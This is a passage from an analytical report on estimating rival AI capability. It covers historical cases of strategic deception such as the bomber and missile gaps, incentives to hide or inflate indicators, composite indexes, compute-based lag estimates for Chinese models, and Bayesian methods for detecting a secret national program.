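Suppose, using invented numbers, that a secret bomb program would produce such a silence in the journals 80% of the time, and ordinary wartime disruption would produce it 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 4 in favor of a secret program. If the journals are still arriving and still contain papers on other areas of physics, disruption becomes a worse explanation. If disruption would produce this more selective silence only 4% of the time, while the figure for a secret program stays at 80%, the ratio rises to 20. An analyst should therefore check whether papers on neighboring subjects have also stopped appearing.

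American physicists began voluntarily withholding fission papers in 1940, well before the United States had a full-scale bomb program. The lack of published papers showed that they thought the subject was dangerous, but not how far their work had progressed or whether they knew how to build a weapon. Stalin's government also did not have to rely on Flyorov's inference, because Soviet intelligence had obtained reports on British bomb research by the end of 1941.

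No published study appears to have measured a comparable silence among AI researchers. In the closest example, Haag notes that China stopped reporting its supercomputers to the Top500 ranking around 2023, not long after the United States restricted chip exports. China may have wanted to hide powerful machines, protect their suppliers from sanctions or avoid revealing that progress had slowed, and the missing entries don't show which.

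The decline in papers from industry is also weak evidence of a secret government project, because companies have commercial reasons to keep their methods private. It would be more informative if a group that normally publishes stopped. If a team averages four papers a year, and papers appear independently at a steady rate, the probability of a year without any is e^(−4), or about 2%. An analyst could follow several such teams and check whether their members had changed jobs, started companies or switched topics. If several teams working on the same problem stopped publishing at once, while their colleagues kept publishing on other subjects, the case for a secret project would be much stronger.

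## Hiding strength and exaggerating it

The American physicists whose silence alerted Flyorov were hiding what they could do. A rival may instead gain by showing its strength, or by claiming strength it doesn't have. Analysts can better judge whether a government's or company's figures are likely to be too high or too low if they know whether it would prefer to hide, show or exaggerate its strength.

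### When it pays to look weak or strong

A country that looks weak mainly gains time, because other governments have less reason to tighten export controls or speed up their own programs if they think it is far behind. On September 11, 1962, the Soviet news agency Tass announced that the Soviet Union had no need to place missiles in other countries, such as Cuba. A ship carrying the first missiles had reached Cuba three days earlier. According to *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981* (Mihalka, 1982), the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev planned to reveal the missiles only after they were in place.

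Looking strong can deter an attack, and it helps companies attract customers and investors. It could also weaken support for export controls, since there is little point in refusing to sell chips to a country that does well without them. But US officials might instead conclude from the same success that the controls were too loose.

Exaggeration can also provoke the other side into arming. In the late 1930s, inflated figures for German forces in the British press were pushing Britain to rearm, so Germany began to give the impression that it would only keep pace with the British program. Mihalka argues that the Soviet Union likewise exaggerated its forces when they were weak and played them down when they were strong. But boasting is not a reliable sign of weakness, because strong countries and companies boast too.

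The wording of a foreign law can change whether a rival gains from hiding its strength or exaggerating it. ChinaTalk describes two proposals by John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China. In December 2025 he suggested capping China's total AI compute at 10% of the American total. Under that rule, China could import more if its existing total looked small. His later bill, the SCALE Act, would instead allow exports of chips up to 10% more powerful than the best that China can make at scale. Chinese buyers and Nvidia would then benefit if Huawei's chips looked better than they were.

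### Conflicting interests within one country

Chinese AI developers have reasons to report less compute than they use. According to ChinaTalk, a low figure makes a developer look efficient and draws less attention from officials who enforce export controls. ChinaTalk therefore raised DeepSeek's reported chip-hours for V3 by half. V3's size and token count are consistent with either figure. The reported one implies that the chips ran at 33% of their peak 16-bit speed, and the higher one implies 22%.

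Chip makers and local officials often have an incentive to exaggerate. Huawei wants customers to believe that it can deliver large numbers of chips, and a city looks more successful if its total includes data centers still under construction. But Huawei may also want to hide its output from the US government, particularly if the chips contain foreign parts that it was not supposed to get.

An estimate based on developers' disclosures is likely to be too low, and one based on official totals is likely to be too high. Averaging the two would give the right answer only by luck, because nobody knows how large either error is.

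Even a government that wants to deceive may fail to coordinate its own organizations. The Soviet Union took great care to hide its missiles on the way to Cuba, but its construction crews laid out the sites in the same pattern they used at home, without camouflage. American U-2 spy planes photographed the sites. Mihalka suspects nobody had told the crews what a U-2 could photograph.

### The bomber gap

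In April 1955, American observers in Moscow saw as many as ten Bison bombers flying together in rehearsals for the May Day parade. The Bison was a new Soviet jet that seemed able to reach the United States. *NSC Briefing* (1955), written for the US National Security Council, reports that the Air Force inferred from this sighting that at least 17 Bisons existed and that Soviet factories should complete 247 by the end of 1957.

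The more famous display came in July. According to CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, what appear to have been the same ten Bisons flew past the reviewing stand in different formations, which gave the impression of at least 20. Analysts assumed there could be 40 in all, since some aircraft are always under repair. Other accounts differ. Mihalka counts 29 planes in three groups, while Arms Control Wonk (2012) describes ten bombers of two types passing six times.

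If the CIA's version is right, the repeat flight doubled the count and the allowance for aircraft under repair doubled it again. The allowance was a mistake because a country trying to look strong has good reason to fly every aircraft it can, so the ten aircraft were probably all the Bisons that existed.

The forecasts were much further off. Garthoff reports in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that between 1955 and 1957 US agencies projected a force of 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers. The Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus about 50 that served as tankers. Analysts had assumed that it would want a large bomber fleet, but it decided to concentrate on missiles.

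In July 1956, U-2 photographs of nine Soviet long-range bomber bases showed no Bisons, although the Air Force had claimed there were almost 100. US estimates still remained much too high until the end of 1957, according to one CIA history. Analysts also needed evidence about aircraft factories before they could lower their forecasts. Another CIA history, *The End of the Bomber Gap*, oversimplifies this by treating the photographs as settling the question.

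The popular story that a Soviet trick created the bomber gap is mostly wrong. The Air Force made its forecast of 247 bombers three months before the July display, and Verrier's *Overestimating Soviet Airpower* traces American overestimates back to the early 1940s. In 1956 the Soviets tried to correct the impression by showing the visiting US general Nathan Twining only seven heavy bombers and some outdated factories. But they would have done the same if they had been hiding a large fleet, so the visit provided little evidence of the fleet's real size. Marshal Zhukov also undermined the attempt by telling the visitors that more bombers were in production.

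### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Khrushchev then began to claim that Soviet factories were producing ICBMs in large numbers. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more of them than the United States.

Garthoff and Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, give US agencies' estimates for mid-1961. The figure for launchers in September 1961 comes from *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

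| Date of estimate | Who made it | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | US agencies jointly | up to 500 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | about 200 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | about 50 |
| September 1961 | US agencies jointly | 10 to 25 |
| Later finding | | 4 |

Sputnik was dramatic new evidence, but it made US estimates of Soviet missile progress worse. Before the launch, US agencies expected the first Soviet ICBMs to be ready in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. Afterward they changed the date to 1958 or 1959.

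Analysts also drew opposite conclusions from the same observation. The Soviets paused ICBM testing for a long period in 1958 and 1959. The Air Force thought the missile worked and the Soviets were already deploying it. The CIA, Army and Navy thought the missile had problems, and they were right.

American satellites and a spy resolved the dispute. The first successful Corona satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel working for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. By September US agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. If sites were scattered at random, a search with 50% coverage would have about a 0.1% chance (0.5^10) of missing all of ten sites, but a 25% chance of missing both of two. Partial coverage could therefore rule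 out a large missile force but not a small one. Likewise, a partial search for secret data centers could rule out a large number of them but not a few.

Mihalka emphasizes Soviet deception, while Garthoff mostly blames a lack of information and a habit of assuming the worst. Garthoff's explanation fits the evidence better, because boasts alone could not have convinced analysts who had good photographs. Khrushchev's claims were also plausible because the Soviet Union was strong in shorter-range missiles. The September 1961 estimate lowered the count of ICBM launchers but confirmed 250 to 300 launchers for missiles that could reach Europe and other nearby targets.

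Historians also disagree about who knew the truth. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and Mihalka writes that the Eisenhower administration already knew from U-2 flights that the Soviets had few ICBMs. Bird and Bird reply, in effect, that the U-2 had not photographed most of the places where missiles might be. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, quotes CIA director Allen Dulles on two briefings of Kennedy that covered Soviet missiles. But in August 1960 the official estimate still allowed for up to 700 ICBMs by mid-1963, so Dulles had no firm basis for telling Kennedy that there was no gap.

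The bluff ended badly for the Soviet Union. The United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programs, and by 1961 it was well ahead in ICBMs.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason with knowledge. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* (1989) describes the original plan as a multibillion-dollar effort to leap past American technology. American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a book that the United States would be in deep trouble without an organized response.

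John McCarthy, another leading American AI researcher, visited the project and reported in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) that it had about 40 engineers and computer scientists, borrowed from companies for three years each. When he asked who was working on common sense, which the project's goals required, the answer was "no-one". He expected the Japanese to build the new hardware but not to make it intelligent within ten years.

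McCarthy was largely right. When the machine appeared in the United States in 1989, it impressed experts but did less for AI than they had expected. In a New York Times story about the project's end, reproduced on a San José State University page, its head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, acknowledged criticism that the project had failed to achieve its "grand goals".

The project hid very little. Garvey describes it as open, international and without plans for commercial products, and argues that American experts nevertheless portrayed it as an economic threat. Governments believed them and funded their own AI projects. According to Donahue in *The Next Generation Computer*, the American project was the Strategic Computing Initiative.

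Garvey also questions the later view that the project was a failure. It is unfair to judge a research project by products it never planned to sell, but this one did miss its own technical goals. Foreign observers did much of the exaggerating in this case, and any of them could have corrected it by asking how many people worked on the project and what they were working on.

### Who benefits from an estimate

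The people who know most about a rival's technology often have something to gain from what others believe about it. McCarthy noticed that Western computer scientists were using the Japanese project to spur on their own governments. Feigenbaum knew the project unusually well, but he also led a major research group in the field he wanted the United States to support. McCarthy himself wanted more money for basic research.

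Nvidia could sell more chips if Washington believed that export controls no longer made a difference. Its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, argued that China already had enough computing power for frontier AI and made 60% or more of the world's "mainstream" chips. ChinaTalk replies that this figure probably includes the simple chips in cars and washing machines. It estimates that one Nvidia B200 does as much arithmetic as about 20,000 typical car chips. Huang's argument that China can combine many weaker AI chips is stronger, and Meituan's LongCat 2.0 gives it some support.

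American AI developers can cite a strong Chinese rival to argue for government support or lighter regulation, and can accuse competitors of distillation to argue for restrictions on them. Their claims deserve attention because only they can see who uses their models, but this also means outsiders can't check figures such as Anthropic's counts of fraudulent accounts. Companies that build on open-weight models, or sell chips to run them, have the opposite interest.

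A government agency that runs export controls can cite a low estimate of China's chip production as evidence that the controls work, or a high one as a reason to tighten them. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US controls, gave Congress an upper estimate of Huawei's 2025 output that proved far too low. The error suited his agency, but it may not have been deliberate, since analysts outside government had also guessed too low.

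The military services also had a stake in their estimates during the missile gap. The Air Force stood to receive more money if the Soviet Union had many ICBMs, and its estimate for mid-1961 was four times the Army's and Navy's. The Army and Navy competed with it for the same budget, so their lower estimates served them too.

A source that has a stake in the answer or keeps its evidence secret can still be right. When the CIA lowered its estimates of Soviet bombers in November 1956, some members of Congress suspected that the White House had ordered the change to save money. The new figures were more accurate, but the CIA could not make a convincing case for them without revealing the U-2. CAISI faces a milder form of this problem when it bases its findings on private tests.

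**Chinese media.** State-run newspapers have reason to report that China is catching up and to reject claims that its companies copied American models. They can correctly say that Chinese models come within a few months of the frontier on some tests and that American companies use distillation too, but neither fact shows how a particular Chinese model would do on tests its developer has never seen. A Chinese newspaper's report of a failed project or a chip shortage would be stronger evidence, because the paper would have less reason to invent it.

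### What it costs to hide or inflate each indicator

A large data center is hard to hide because it takes many months to build and has to release its heat. A model is a set of files, so a developer can hide one by not releasing it, though it loses sales by doing so. Exaggerating a released model's ability is much harder, because outsiders can run the model. Patent counts are easy to inflate because a trivial invention counts as much as an important one, and a government can pay companies to file more.

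It also matters who keeps the records. China can't change Nvidia's accounts, but its ministries decide how to count the country's computing power.

Physical deception can be expensive and still fail. In the 1960s, Czechoslovakia built fake missile ramps and staged false troop movements to mislead NATO about its strength. A former Czechoslovak intelligence officer quoted by Mihalka said that the operation was very costly and that NATO's military command had not reacted.

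The ratings below are rough judgments of the cost to a rival, including lost sales and the risk of getting caught.

| Indicator | Cost to hide | Cost to inflate |
|---|---|---|
| Legal chip imports | High: foreign sellers report their revenue | High: the sellers' accounts would not match |
| Smuggled chips | Medium: smugglers need false papers and intermediaries | Low: several dealers can advertise the same chips |
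| Chips rented abroad | Medium: customers need front companies to pass the new checks | Low: a company can announce plans it never carries out |
| Domestic chip production | Medium: makers can keep output secret, but suppliers know part of it | Low: a production target costs nothing to announce |
| Official computing totals | Low: a ministry can stop publishing them | Low: a change of precision can double the figure |
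| Large data centers | High: construction and heat are visible from above | High: even an empty shell costs about a third as much as a working site |
| Small data centers | Low: they look like many other buildings | Medium: the owner needs many convincing buildings |
| Public benchmark scores | Low: a developer can leave out results | Low: a developer can tune a model to known tests |
| Private benchmark scores | Medium: deliberate failure can cost customers | High: the developer has not seen the questions |
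| Released models | High: a developer can't take back published weights | High: outsiders can test them, although distillation can mislead |
| Unreleased models | Low: the developer loses only sales and publicity | Low to claim, high to prove: a convincing demonstration needs real ability |
| Reported training costs | Low: a developer can leave out experiments | Low: outsiders can't see its records |
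| Number of researchers | Medium: colleagues notice when known people disappear | Low: officials can count part-time staff and unrelated degrees |
| Scientific papers | Medium: authors lose recognition, and a sudden silence is suspicious | Low for totals, medium for citations: weak papers are easy to write but harder to get cited |
| Patents | Low: companies can rely on trade secrets | Low: governments can subsidize weak applications |
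| Business use and revenue | Medium: listed companies must publish accounts | Medium: auditors check revenue, but survey answers are easy to exaggerate |

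## Combining indicators into one estimate

No single indicator covers a country's best model, its computing power and its use of AI, so analysts combine several. Some average them into one score. Others work out how inputs such as chips produce capability, or use each observation to revise a probability.

### Composite indexes

A composite index puts every indicator on a common scale, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool compares 36 countries on 42 indicators. A panel of experts helped to set its default weights, and users can change them (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, 2024). The Global AI Index, from the news company Tortoise Media, covers 83 countries with 122 indicators. Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* notes that many of these indicators are not specific to AI.

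China's rank varies widely between indexes. Haag lists it as second in Stanford's tool, 11th in a UN innovation index, 23rd in an index of government readiness and 30th in the International Monetary Fund's index of AI preparedness. The IMF index includes the number of landline telephones and the reliability of the postal service, so a low rank there is not evidence of weak models.

Stanford's 2025 AI ranking gave the United States a score of 78.60 and China 36.95, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. The ranking may understate China's position because two of its four infrastructure indicators concern supercomputers, which China has stopped reporting. It also counts private investment, which may miss government funding. Haag cites research that Chinese local governments put about $184 billion into AI-related companies over a decade.

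*Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, 2025) gives enough detail to show where a score comes from. Each figure below is the number of points a country earned, and the weight is the most it could have earned.

| Dimension | Weight | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 20 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| Industry and economy | 20 | 14.8 | 11.2 |
| Technical performance | 15 | 12.9 | 10.0 |
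| Education and talent | 15 | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| AI for science | 10 | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| Policy and governance | 10 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Social impact | 10 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Total | 100 | 68.1 | 59.4 |

Policy and governance accounts for 3.6 points of the American lead, more than technical performance does. Li and Yin attribute this partly to the rapid growth of American AI legislation, which is weak evidence of what American models can do. China leads only in social impact, which covers the use of AI in daily life. China would rank first if social impact made up more than about 31% of the total weight and the other dimensions were reduced in proportion.

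GAO avoids giving indicators fixed weights. Under its framework, analysts choose an outcome, such as influence over global technical standards, and then pick indicators relevant to it. Two analysts may still pick different indicators, but readers can at least see which outcome each was assessing.

### Weights and the weakest input

In this invented example, country A has more computing power, while country B has slightly more researchers and much more electricity.

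| | Compute | Researchers | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 60 | 35 |
| Country B | 50 | 65 | 60 |

With equal weights, A leads by 62 to 58. If compute counts for 20% and the other two inputs for 40% each, B leads by 60 to 56. If only the weakest input counts, B leads by 50 to 35, and A could double its compute without raising its score.

ARI defends the weakest-input rule on the grounds that chips are useless without power and that neither helps without data and people. The rule works well for chips and electricity. If a country's chips need 10 gigawatts and it has only 8, it can run four-fifths of them. The rule works less well for chips and researchers, because good researchers can find methods that need less compute. The scores must also share a meaningful unit. A 35 for electricity is a tighter limit than a 50 for compute only if both scores measure how much AI work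 the input could support.

### The compute gap and the capability gap

For a single model, the relationship between inputs and capability can be written as:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency

Efficiency here means how much ability a developer gets from each FLOP. If two developers are equally efficient, the follower's lag depends on the ratio of their compute and on how fast the leader's compute grows:

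lag in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year. At that rate, the tenfold gap that the Institute for Progress projects between the top American and Chinese developers would amount to a lag of 17 to 20 months, whereas measured lags are mostly four to nine months.

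In January 2025, the lag estimated from compute was also much longer than the observed one. Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing 2.9-fold a year in China and 4.8-fold elsewhere, and that Chinese developers would need about two years to reach the leaders' level at the time. Two years of growth at China's rate implies a gap of about eightfold, or 16 months by the formula. DeepSeek's R1, released the same month, was between one and four months behind.

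Several adjustments reduce the expected lag. The numbers after the first row are illustrative, except for the 2.5-fold improvement in methods, which Moonshot reported between Kimi K2 and K3, about a year apart.

| Assumption added at each step | Compute ratio | Yearly growth | Expected lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 to 5 | 17 to 20 months |
| Everyone's methods improve 2.5-fold a year | 10 | 10 to 12.5 | 11 to 12 months |
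| The leader spends half as large a share of its compute on development | 5 | 10 to 12.5 | about 8 months |
| The follower gets twice as much ability from each FLOP | 2.5 | 10 to 12.5 | 4 to 5 months |

These steps reproduce the measured lags, but an analyst with three adjustable numbers could reproduce almost any lag. The match is therefore weak support for the steps, and each one needs its own evidence.

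Better methods shorten a rival's lag even if both countries have them, because the same compute ratio puts the rival fewer months behind when the frontier moves faster. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that methods leak quickly through papers, staff who change jobs and the behavior of released models. Google provides good evidence that compute alone does not determine a model's quality. It owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, yet The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* cites a report that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late because it had missed performance targets.

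**Compute for customers.** Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped American developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs other services, such as recommender systems. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) says that even American developers spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models, so a country with much less compute in total can still concentrate enough of it to train one. But Chinese developers serve customers too, and Moonshot ran short of capacity after launching K3. Nobody has published comparable figures for how developers in the two countries divide their chips among these uses, so the halving in the table is a guess.

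Adding ChinaTalk's estimate of chips rented abroad raises China's total by a little over half. If the tenfold ratio leaves out these chips, including them would shorten the expected lag by about two months. Some developers depend on rented chips more than the national total suggests. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing. If development time is inversely proportional to compute, Moonshot gets at least half of its compute abroad. The report relies on unnamed sources, and a company that wants the restrictions lifted has reason to stress the damage.

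Distillation could give a follower more ability per FLOP. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi calls the Chinese model K3 "somewhat distilled" and judges it closer to the frontier in post-training than in pre-training, as one would expect if distillation had helped. The Decoder quotes Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, who thinks distillation alone can't explain K3's results. It also quotes the founder of SemiAnalysis, who says a small, very talented team made up for much of its shortage of compute. Outsiders can't separate these two causes, or tell whether Chinese methods are more efficient than American ones, because they don't know how much compute the closed American models used.

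tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the distinction matters more than the lag itself. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States, which includes smuggled chips as well as distillation. If American developers slowed down, the derived part would slow too, and China might not catch up as fast as its current lag suggests.

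**Differences that benchmarks miss.** The true lag may also be longer than the measured one. UK AISI and CAISI found K3 well below the best American models in cyber tests, though it ranked near them on general benchmarks. scaling01 notes that the usual indexes don't account for how many tokens a model needs, and that more thorough safety testing may delay American releases by about a month. Unreleased models would add to the true lag. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu AI, who said the gap might be widening because American companies keep many models private. Tang has no reason to flatter American rivals, but such a warning could help Chinese developers get more chips and money.

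The evidence is strongest for shared methods, which also account for the largest single reduction in the table. There is enough evidence to show that rented chips and distillation both help, but not enough to estimate by how many months.

### How forecasts have held up

In a spring 2025 commentary, RAND predicted that China would probably match American models that year. China did not do so on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where Kimi K2 Thinking, the leading Chinese release of that autumn, was six or seven months behind. RAND also argued in the commentary that the lasting American advantage lay in total computing power. That claim has held up, as has Blablová and Rahman's forecast that China was not about to overtake the West in compute.

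AI Futures Project expected China to stay three to six months behind the United States through 2028, and many readers thought this underestimated China. Of four leading Chinese models released between November 2025 and July 2026, only Kimi K3 was within that range of the American trend line, so the forecast has been slightly too favorable to China so far.

The claims made around K3's release have held up less well. Axios announced in July 2026 that China had erased the American lead. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that K3 had fallen from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis's index as American companies released new models. SemiAnalysis, by contrast, had written about a week before the release that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". The word "truly" makes that forecast hard to refute, but K3 fell short of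 the frontier by less than most readers would have inferred from it.

Whether the gap has closed since 2025 depends on the measure. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence's average gap over the previous 12 months was 10 to 15%, and China Daily put the gap at 3% in October. The lag measured by ECI has neither grown nor shrunk steadily. If training compute alone had determined the lag, it would have grown by about four months each year at the growth rates of January 2025.

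One forecast that can soon be checked is scaling01's projection that Moonshot would match the score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview around December 23, 2026, with a 90% range from November 7 to February 22, 2027. A successor to K3 released six months after it would arrive within that range, but one released after 12 months would arrive too late.

According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), American limits on overseas data centers and new blocks against distillation were delaying Z.ai's GLM-5.5. The article appeared a week after the data center rule took effect, and existing customers have until February to stop using the chips. If GLM-5.5 was late in November, the distillation blocks or canceled plans for new capacity are more likely causes than a loss of chips already in use.

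### Correlated and staged evidence

An analyst can combine observations by multiplying their likelihood ratios only if the observations are conditionally independent. This means that whether the analyst assumes the rival is strong or weak, seeing one sign must not make another more or less likely.

Suppose a newspaper reports a secret AI program. It would publish such a report in 80% of cases where a program exists and 20% where none does, so the report is four times as likely if the program exists, a likelihood ratio of 4. A second newspaper then reports the same thing. If it investigated separately and is equally reliable, the combined ratio is 16. But if there is a 75% chance that it repeated the first report, the chance of a second report is 95% with a program and 80% without one. The second report's ratio is then only about 1.2, and the combined ratio is about 4.8.

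The same caution applies to numerical estimates. Averaging two equally good estimates with independent errors reduces the uncertainty by 29%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is 5%, and averaging even a hundred such estimates would reduce the uncertainty by only about 10%. The public estimates of chip smuggling rely on many of the same cases, so a third estimate built from the same press reports should barely narrow the range. Composite indexes also share evidence. Li and Yin took much of theirs from Stanford's AI Index, so their finding that the United States leads adds little to Stanford's own.

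Deception creates a stronger kind of correlation, because a government that stages one sign will probably stage others to match. Suppose each of two signs appears 80% of the time if the rival is strong and 5% if it is weak. Seeing both gives a ratio of 256 if they are independent. Now allow a 10% chance that a weak rival is running a campaign that produces both signs:

chance of both signs if strong = 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%

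chance of both signs if weak = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 10.2%

The ratio drops from 256 to about 6. More signs of the same kind can't raise it above 10, because a weak rival would still produce all of them at least 10% of the time. To exceed that limit, the analyst needs evidence the campaign could not fake, such as a high score on a private test.

### A secret national program

AI Futures Project imagines China pooling 10% of the world's AI compute in one national effort. At the end of 2025, that share was about 2 million H100e, more than ChinaTalk estimates all Chinese companies could use without renting chips abroad. A program with 300,000 H100e is easier to imagine. If it used Huawei chips as efficient as those at Horinger, it would need about 630 megawatts, nearly four times what that campus was using in August 2026.

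The table gives a plausible order of events if the government takes some chips from companies and also builds new sites. The delays are rough judgments based on how long Chinese data centers take to build, the roughly three months Epoch AI allows between chips' delivery and use, and the 18 months before patent applications become public.

| Months after the decision | Indicator | Likely change | Innocent explanation |
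|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Researchers | Well-known engineers leave their jobs and stop traveling | A new startup, or wider travel limits |
| 1 to 6 | Commercial AI services | Companies ration access and rental prices rise | A surge in demand |
| 3 to 24 | Data centers | Large sites appear that have no known customers | An ordinary state-owned cloud company |
| 6 to 12 | Released models | Companies that gave up chips release models less often | Export controls |
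| 12 to 18 | Papers | Several related teams have published nothing for a year | Commercial secrecy |
| 18 or more | Patents | Fewer applications appear in certain fields | An end to subsidies |
| Unknown | Secret model | Nothing, until someone uses or leaks it | No such model exists |

Chip imports might not change if the program relied on chips already in China. Released models would mislead an analyst most, because they would fall further behind while China's best model improved. An analyst who tracked only benchmarks would conclude that China was falling behind.

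Suppose the analyst starts with a 5% probability that a secret program exists, then sees engineers disappear (a likelihood ratio of 3), companies ration access (2) and an unexplained data center start up (4). Multiplying the ratios gives 24 and raises the probability to 56%. But a new state-owned cloud company could have hired the engineers, taken the chips and built the site. If that possibility lowers the combined ratio to 4, the probability is 17%. The most useful next step is to look for customers. A cloud company would advertise its services and sign contracts, while a secret program would have no reason to do either unless it needed a cover story.

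### Is compute the best single indicator?

Haag calls compute the clearest measure of a country's ability to develop and deploy AI. RAND compares AI systems to virtual employees and argues that ten times as much compute lets an economy employ about ten times as many of them. AI Futures Project says OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff. It also models a case in which AI multiplies research talent a thousandfold but progress speeds up only 25-fold, because researchers lack the compute to test their ideas. The 25-fold figure is modeled rather than measured, and Google's late release of Gemini shows that plentiful compute does not guarantee a good product.

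The case for talent is based on companies like Moonshot, which developed K3 with about 300 employees. Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind, quoted in The Decoder, argues that a small lab with good judgment can make a frontier model with less compute, even if it can't afford to serve one. Her argument is strong for estimating how good a rival's best model could be, but weak for estimating how widely the rival could deploy AI. Such talent is also hard to use as an indicator because analysts usually recognize it only after the model comes out.

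China's advantage is largest in energy. Haag reports that China has about 3,200 gigawatts of generating capacity and the United States 1,293, and that China's net additions in 2024 were more than 15 times America's. TIME quotes an expert who considers energy the input in which the United States is least competitive. Data centers use 2.3% of China's energy and 8.9% of America's, so China could power many more chips than it has. But under the weakest-input rule, spare electricity adds nothing while chips are scarce. Generating capacity would become a much better indicator if China could buy or make enough chips to use it.

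Adoption is arguably the most important indicator, since a model has little effect if few people use it. In one international survey that Haag cites, 89% of Chinese respondents and 53% of Americans reported using AI. In another, on generative AI, the figures were 81% and 69%. The official American survey of businesses gives a much lower figure, 9.4%, because its question is different and its sample is more representative. Revenue, however, favors the United States, with China's six leading AI firms earning about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. Low prices and free services could explain part of that gap, so the number of tokens each country's users process would be a better measure, but few companies publish it.
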